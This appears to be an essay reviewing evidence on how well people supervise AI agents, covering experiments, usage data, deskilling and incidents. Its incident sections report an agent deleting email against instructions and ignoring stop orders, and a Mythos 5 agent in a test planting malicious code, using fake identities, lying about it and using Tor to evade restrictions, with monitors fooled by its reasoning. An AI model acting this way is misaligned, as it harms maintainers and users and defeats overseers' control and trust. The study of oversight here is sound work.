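Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants were very or extremely confident that they could identify problems in AI output. They noticed problems about as often as less confident participants did, but the estimate is imprecise, and they could have been anywhere from about half to one and a half times as likely to notice them. The results give no sign that asking people how good they are at spotting problems would help a company choose a supervisor.

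People's confidence in work they have just checked is not a much better guide to whether they caught a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in the first round of their experiment, average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when participants had fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the task in which they caught the defect.

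*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a program's result is right. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones, which gives a signal detection sensitivity (d') of about 0.6. They were similarly confident about both kinds. Poor explanations of the assertions made them more confident than no explanation did.

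A better interface can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people using a new interface to review an agent's work found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer.

In an experiment with simulated workplace emails, *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) found that people were more confident when they had correctly classified an email as phishing or legitimate. A supervisor's doubt about a particular action may therefore be a good reason to get a second opinion, even if their general confidence is a poor guide to their ability.

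### What the warnings changed

The warnings made a much clearer difference than participants' jobs. The gap between 8.6% with the disclaimer and 25.0% with the alert is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each person's three answers are counted as one (p ≈ 0.006). The difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance.

The paper by Li and colleagues reports conflicting group sizes. According to the text, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups as uneven as those in the tables. If Li and colleagues collected the data at different times, or moved people between groups, the groups might have differed in more than the warning they saw.

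The warnings could also have made people more willing to report a problem without making them better at recognising one. If 3% of people who saw the disclaimer would have reported something odd about an honest agent, an alert that only lowered the amount of evidence people needed before reporting could raise the catch rate from 8.6% to 25.0% and the false-alarm rate from 3% to about 12%. The rise in correct identifications suggests that people did learn something, though the alert drew their attention to the suspicious output. In real use, an automated check would first have to find that output.

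The alert helped most when the problem was easy to verify. With it, the share of people who noticed the problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web research, but only from 7.9% to 15% for taxi fares and from 9.3% to 15% for email. These figures are rough because only about 20 people did each task with the alert. Still, Li and colleagues' explanation makes sense. They say that anyone can reread a letter, but checking a fare means looking it up elsewhere.

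General warnings have done little to change behavior in other experiments. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A permanent label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably make them less convinced that they were right. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before they could edit an AI's text, but this did not reliably affect how often they changed it.

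These results are a reason for caution about the constant reminder in the study by Li and colleagues. The reminder more than doubled the share of answers reporting something odd, but the participants were answering a direct question. The study doesn't show that the reminder would lead more people to stop an agent without being asked.

Warnings can even reassure people. Some participants who noticed no problem said the alerts made them feel safer, and many in the reminder and alert groups trusted AI more afterwards. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests this may be because people take a disclaimer as a sign that the system is honest.

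Seeing the agent make a mistake might help people catch defects more than a warning does, but perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous piece of code had visibly failed. When one correct piece of code came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

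### When people know an agent may lie

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players question two AI agents about an incident, knowing that one has permission to lie. Players chose the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 completed games (a d' of only about 0.2), when guessing would give 50%. Because the players were looking for deception, inattention can't explain this poor result.

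The deceptive agent tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers, and a simple rule based on such clues picked the right agent 75.6% of the time. But players could ask each agent only a few questions and had only the agents' own words to judge by, whereas someone choosing a job candidate can also read the CVs.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help much with human liars either. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises research in which people such as police officers were not significantly better than others at detecting lies. Structured methods, such as questioning people strategically about known evidence or systematically analysing what they say, can reach around 70% accuracy. IT professionals may well, therefore, be as easy for an agent to deceive as general users. Both groups would probably do better to check an agent's claims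 against an independent source, such as the taxi company's own price list, than to judge whether its answers seem honest.

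## How experienced users supervise agents in daily work

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which items were dangerous, so they could count how many of them people caught. Nobody has a list of the dangerous actions in ordinary work. Usage data can still show how people's supervision changes with experience, and interviews can suggest why, but neither measures what share of dangerous actions people catch.

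### More automatic approval and more interruptions

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions by hand. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

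Anthropic sees the two trends together as a sign of "active monitoring", in which experienced users no longer check routine steps but watch for moments when they need to step in. But habit may instead have made them less careful, and they may interrupt more because they give the agent longer and harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible cause in a footnote.

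The reasons for interrupting fit the second reading slightly better. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Preventing harm isn't among the listed reasons, but some of the corrections may have prevented it, and the list covers only about two thirds of interruptions.

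Part of the rise in interruptions may also come from the approval settings. Users who approve each action can reject one at the prompt, but users who have turned prompts off have to interrupt the agent. If people interrupted 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% under manual approval, moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, even if no one became more watchful. This example requires a very large difference between the two modes, so the settings probably explain only some of the rise.

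The most experienced users may also have been different from the start. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

More interventions don't always mean better supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news. A supervisor may intervene less because the agent has improved or because they have stopped watching, and the count alone doesn't distinguish the two.

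Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how much harm users caught. To test whether users actively monitor the agent, researchers could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions at random points in normal sessions and follow the same people as they gain experience. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns at random would stop at most about 9% of the planted actions. Someone who is actively monitoring should interrupt planted actions much more often than ordinary turns of similar difficulty. Researchers could also assign the starting approval mode at random to separate the effect of experience from that of the settings.

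The February figures also describe people who started with manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps, so many new users will never form the habit of approving each action.

### Expertise in the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

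The rating reflects a person's expertise in the task at hand, not their career experience. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow.

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. A session counted as having hit trouble if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error or repeated attempts at the same thing.

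| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

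These figures come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and they control for whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement occurs between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

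Some of the gap between novices and experts may come from how Anthropic measured it, because the ratings of expertise and success both use the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and also makes a passed test more likely to appear in the transcript. When a session goes badly, the agent has more chances to correct the user, who then looks less expert. Among sessions that hit trouble, selection may instead make the gap look smaller, since experts tended to get stuck on more valuable, and presumably harder, problems.

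A verified success also isn't necessarily safe, since an agent could delete a colleague's files and still pass every test. The analysis shows that people who understand a task are better at steering an agent towards a goal and recovering from errors they can see, but not that they notice dangers nobody has pointed out.

Experts may even have more chances to miss a dangerous action, because each of their prompts set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in novice sessions. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

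### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers did most of their supervising before and after an agent's run.

Before the agent started work, some users wrote standing instructions for it or listed things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code himself and gave them to the agent as a starting point.

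Developers noticed trouble during a run through indirect signs, such as the run taking unusually long. Similarly, some users interrupted Claude Code because it was slow or stuck. One developer found that redirecting an agent that had gone wrong didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

These developers rarely watched their agents in real time, which is weak evidence against the idea of active monitoring. It is weak because the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and because 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft.

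Developers reviewed an agent's code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer spent a long time working out how the code was organised just to change a font size. Each correction by the agent could also alter other parts of the program, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

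To save time, many of the experienced users treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One said reviewing test results was easier than reading the code. Another argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests.

But code can pass its tests and still have a security flaw, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in both. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more when they agreed. This check has a similar weakness if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

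### Lapses that people don't notice

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were told that the supplied tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code. They still left 43 of 71 hidden defects unfixed. One explained that they had "assumed the solution was correct" when the tests passed.

Feedback did little to correct participants' overconfidence. After the first round, they saw which of their solutions had failed, but their average confidence on tasks with a hidden defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

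Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, which can be a sensible use of time. Others noticed a lapse in their checking only afterwards. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Users who notice a lapse only afterwards can't correct it while it is happening, and a dangerous action may not leave a sign as obvious as a made-up article.

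Visible activity was a poor guide to how well participants checked. Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed. When they fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% when they missed one. They also took longer, at 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A company that judged supervisors by how often they clicked, commented or interrupted could therefore reward people who don't check well.

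### Twice the output and less review

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
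|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, but the number of reviewers did not keep up, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. Reviewers mostly dealt with the extra work by approving without comment. Output rose by similar amounts for junior and senior engineers, but He and colleagues don't compare how well the two groups reviewed.

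The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, while total output grew by a factor of about 1.8. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

Reverts are an even weaker measure of missed danger. A flawed change is reverted only if someone notices the problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious flaw and developers notice and revert half of them, so 2% of all changes are reverted. If weaker review lets the flawed share double to 8% and developers notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, even though more flawed changes remain.

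Developers may also have repaired more problems instead of reverting them. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6-fold, faster than overall output, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones introduced by AI.

Dangerous changes may also be too rare to affect the rate. If one pull request in 10,000 leaked customers' data, only about 20 of the 196,212 in the study would do so. Many dangerous actions never appear in a pull request. Even when one does, undoing the code change can't retrieve a leaked password.

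AI-written code also gets less review at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower.

### Whether using agents erodes the skill to supervise them

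Experience with agents could make people worse supervisors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at the work they must take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervisors need to understand the task, follow what the agent is doing and question its results. People who hand over their work to agents practise all three less, so their skills fade, and beginners may never acquire them. Tired or deskilled supervisors then approve too readily. The paper also warns that if developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken supervision further. It doesn't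 show that this has happened.

Much of their evidence concerns what people do while AI is helping them. They cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues that found reduced brain connectivity in people using AI to write essays, but people may think less hard when they have help without losing the ability to write alone. They also cite an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi, in which developers said they felt distant from code they hadn't written. The researchers interviewed each developer only once, so they couldn't measure a decline in ability.

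A more direct test comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced an AI that points out such growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they did so in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

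This fits the argument, but the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have differed before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a Norwegian trial, also describes the evidence as scarce. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on work by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings "a reassuring signal".

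The evidence on coding agents is even more limited. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that people who delegated often were worse at fixing hidden defects, but their study had 36 participants and could have missed a moderate effect. Those who delegated most may also have been more skilled to begin with.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it with practice.

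The argument also combines problems that need different remedies. Approval fatigue can lower a supervisor's catch rate within an hour, and a long run of good results can make a supervisor demand more evidence before stopping an action. The supervisor may not have lost any skill in either case, because the threshold for stopping an action (c) can rise while the ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones (d') stays the same.

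A company could find out which problem it has by giving supervisors an announced test before they start using agents and again some months later, and by planting unannounced tests in their normal work. If supervisors still do well on the announced test but miss more of the planted ones, breaks and fewer prompts should help. If their d' on the announced test also falls, they probably need regular practice at doing the work without an agent.

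## Three incidents that depended on one skilled person

Unlike planted tests, incidents show what happens when the danger is real. First-hand accounts of three incidents record what one person in each knew, saw and did in response. The attacker in the XZ Utils case was a human, not an AI agent, but the case is a clear example of an expert catching something that ordinary review had let through.

### A backdoor found through slow logins

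XZ Utils is a set of compression programs used on many Linux systems. In early 2024, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, hidden code that lets an attacker into a computer. Andres Freund, an engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it.

Anyone reviewing the public code had little chance of finding the backdoor, as Freund explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), his message to a security mailing list on 29 March. Most of the harmful code was in compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository. When someone built the software, that line made the build add hidden code to XZ's compression library. Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified their SSH server, the program that handles remote logins, in a way that made it load this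 library. The backdoor could then interfere with the server's check of login keys.

Freund wasn't looking for an attack when he found the backdoor. In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he says he was running speed tests and wanted little background activity on his machine. He noticed SSH processes using a surprising amount of processor time, even though they were rejecting logins with wrong usernames. He traced the extra work to the compression library, then remembered an odd memory warning from his PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier. In his measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

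Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher. He knew roughly how much work a failed login should take and how to find out where any extra time was going. A security specialist who read only the public repository could easily have missed the backdoor.

He also had time to investigate. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that "there wasn't a single point" at which he realised it was a backdoor. He had noticed odd symptoms over several weeks and at first thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy of the software. He could compare how the login program behaved when the backdoor was active and when it was inactive, which nobody can do in the few seconds they might spend on a permission prompt.

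Other people had also noticed that version 5.6.0 caused memory warnings and crashes on some systems. The contributor who had added the hidden code discussed "fixes" on mailing lists and worked around the problems in version 5.6.1. That gave people an innocent explanation, which may have discouraged them from investigating further.

If Freund had missed the backdoor, it would probably have reached many more computers. The distributions that had adopted the new versions had mostly done so in pre-releases, but the backdoor's apparent author had spent weeks trying to get them into Fedora, another Linux distribution, according to a message quoted in a reply to Freund on Mastodon (AndresFreundTec). Oxide's *Discovering the XZ Backdoor with Andres Freund* (2024) credits him with preventing "a pervasive and damaging attack". Someone else might have noticed the slow logins as the software spread,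 but the attacker might have removed the delay in a later version.

### An agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, quoted by Tom's Hardware, included "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

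Yue had used the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to Goldman (2026). She explained that the instruction was lost during context compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). A real inbox probably contains much more text than a test one, so the trial may never have triggered compaction. If so, its success was no evidence that the agent would still ask for approval after compaction.

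She noticed the deletions as they happened and twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. But compaction could drop that promise too, just as it had dropped the original instruction.

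Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

Yue's expertise did not prevent what she called a "rookie mistake", but she knew how to shut down the agent at the computer. A less technical user might have kept typing orders. The agent would presumably have continued through the inbox if Yue had not been looking, and if she had been on a train, she could have watched it but not stopped it.

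### Malicious code from an AI agent under test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026, it carried out 122 test runs in which agents tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that normally block hacking, so these figures don't estimate how often such actions happen in ordinary use.

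In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that its challenge was connected to an open-source project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It proposed a change containing hidden malicious code, then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project.

According to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026), the warning about the code came from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, though AISI's report credits a human maintainer with catching it. Demir was looking for projects to contribute to after applying unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships. A company choosing reviewers by job title or years of experience would probably have overlooked him.

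The agent denied Demir's accusation and used a second account to support the denial. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also replaced the malicious code with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt himself. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a second opinion, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he also ran the code in an isolated environment. Both checks supported his original judgement, and the project's creator rejected the change.

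Claude's opinion was not fully independent, because Anthropic also makes Mythos 5 and related models may share blind spots. Running the code was better evidence because it didn't rely on anyone's explanation, but it was also risky. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of someone who tested its malicious code. On an unprotected computer, the same test could have caused the harm it was meant to prevent, as with the participants in the laptop study who ran malware before judging it.

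AISI, not Demir or the maintainer, was responsible for supervising the agent, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff shut down every run within an hour. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it hadn't, its activity might have continued unnoticed.

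If the maintainer had accepted the change, the malicious code could have reached the project's users. AISI staff found the proposed change quickly once they investigated the alert, so they could probably have warned the maintainer within days. AISI thinks that several of the agents' attempts came close to succeeding, and that safety depended on "human vigilance" because no technical safeguard would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

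### Why the agent's explanations were poor evidence

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation to study why models continued the attack. Mythos 5 often claimed, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but human developers who use such assistants also have these files.

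Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model continued the attack. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for such remarks would therefore have found none in at least 43% of those runs. An automated check that reads the agent's reasoning can have the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

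The researchers gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four, the model more often than not answered, when asked separately, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. A supervisor might therefore learn more by asking a separate question about a proposed action than by reading the explanation the agent gives as it works. But the answers depended on the exact question and the information the model had, so they can't replace outside evidence.

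### Noticing a danger and stopping it

Expertise helped most when the person had independent evidence, enough time to check it and a working way to stop the action. Yue had clear evidence, but little time and no way to stop the agent from where she was.

| | XZ Utils | OpenClaw | Code from the AISI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Processor use | Emails being deleted | What the code did when run |
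| Time to investigate | Weeks | Very little | Hours or longer |
| If nobody intervened | The backdoor could spread with new releases | The agent kept deleting | The change stayed out of the project |
| What stopped it | Distributions replacing the affected versions | Ending the agent's processes | The project's creator rejecting the change |

The maintainer's decision was the easiest to enforce, because a proposed change has no effect on a project until someone accepts it. An unsure maintainer could wait, but any hesitation could let Yue's agent delete more email. If an agent deletes five emails a second, for instance, it deletes 300 during a one-minute run to the computer.

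Freund also needed other people to stop the XZ backdoor. He reported it to Debian and other distributions, another engineer extracted the hidden code, and a third wrote a script to help people check whether their systems were vulnerable. His discovery prevented harm because others acted on it before the backdoored software had spread widely.

In most of the experiments described earlier, participants only had to report a problem or refuse a request, so the results don't show whether they could have stopped an action already under way. The share of dangerous actions a supervisor prevents is the share they notice in time multiplied by the share of those they can stop. Someone who notices 90% but can stop only half of them prevents 45%. More training in recognising danger could raise that to 50% at most, whereas a reliable stop button could raise it to 90%.

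A typed order to stop is unreliable because it works only if the agent follows it. In one of the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs even though the summary of its earlier work included instructions not to. Ending the agent's processes or withdrawing its access to the inbox doesn't depend on its cooperation. Limits set in advance on what an agent can reach don't require anyone to notice the problem.

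### The misses that nobody reports

These incidents show that a skilled person can catch a danger that others miss, and that an expert can notice one and still be unable to stop it. They can't show how often either happens, because people report impressive catches and visible disasters but not dangerous actions that went unnoticed and caused no obvious harm.

This selection can make supervisors look much better than they are. Suppose agents take 1,000 dangerous actions and supervisors catch 200. If the news covers 20 of the catches and five misses that end in disaster, the catch rate among published cases is 80%, while the real rate is 20%. Selection can also make supervisors look worse than they are. If they catch 800 of the actions, but the news covers only eight catches and 20 disasters, the rate among published cases is 29%, while the real rate is 80%.

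Comparisons between experts and novices are just as unreliable, because a person's job affects whether their story spreads. Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views (Fortune, 2026), no doubt partly because she works on AI safety. If an accountant had lost the same emails, few people would have heard about it. Likewise, a student outwitting an AI agent makes a better story than a security engineer rejecting a suspicious change as part of the job.

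Organisations can miss what their own agents do. According to a headline in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026), sources said OpenAI did not notice for a week that its agent had hacked a company. After its own incident, AISI began auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. Such an audit can uncover unreported misses only if the organisation kept records and can recognise a dangerous action in them. To estimate a catch rate, the organisation would also need to know which of those actions a person had a chance to see and whether that person tried to stop them.

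## Experience and vigilance in radiology and airport screening

Radiologists and airport screeners spend much of their working day looking for dangers that are almost never present. Researchers can show them scans known to contain a cancer or a gun and count the misses that never appear in incident reports. Researchers have also compared people with different levels of experience, and tested professionals with both common and rare targets. Most studies of AI agents have not made either comparison.

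### Radiologists given wrong AI suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects people from it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI but in fact simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

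| | Inexperienced (11 readers) | Moderately experienced (11) | Very experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 59.9 | 56.5 | 36.8 |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Their accuracy fell by 37 points when the AI was wrong, compared with 60 for the inexperienced readers, so their drop was a little over a third smaller. The very experienced group had only five readers, but the gap in accuracy is large compared with the variation within the groups, and a rough test using the published standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.001. The moderately experienced readers did barely better than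 the inexperienced ones.

When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital with a good AI could therefore look at its radiologists' everyday accuracy and see little reason to prefer the experienced ones.

A wrong category doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, so these figures exaggerate the likely harm. Everyone had the AI's suggestions throughout, so some of the drop could have come from the 12 mammograms it got wrong being harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. An AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases gives readers many chances to grow suspicious, and a more reliable one might mislead them more when it does fail.

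*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared the same readers with and without a real AI. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans. The AI had raised a false alarm on ten of them. Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no bulge at the falsely flagged spot in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Novices in the malware game were similarly more likely than experts to believe false alarms from antivirus programs.

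But the inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI, which raised their catch rate from 69% to 100%. The experienced readers had little room to improve. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up the AI's alarms, even ones they doubted.

For someone supervising an agent, an automated check that misses a danger is worse than one that raises a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which ten readers used a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also examined those images slightly less closely when using the AI. The report doesn't break down the results by experience, so it is unclear whether experts are as good at catching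 what an AI misses as they are at rejecting its false alarms.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether doctors notice an AI getting worse. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in specialist training and 11 were experienced doctors. They classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, after reading that it was 96% accurate. But the researchers had edited the AI's answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

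In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and participants' accuracy fell to 58%. They therefore overrode it more often than not, but they were still less accurate than people working without the AI.

Half the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. This is a common suggestion for preventing automation bias, and Tufano and colleagues recommend something similar for code review. The trial showed no benefit from answering first. In the last block, people who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. By a rough test, that gap alone could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), so the trial is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

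The accuracy of participants' first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become much harder. Their confidence in those answers did fall, and sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have taken their growing disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were making mistakes themselves. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

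One remedy would be to keep the supervisor's first answer. If it conflicts with an automated check, the software could send the case to someone else instead of prompting the supervisor to reconsider.

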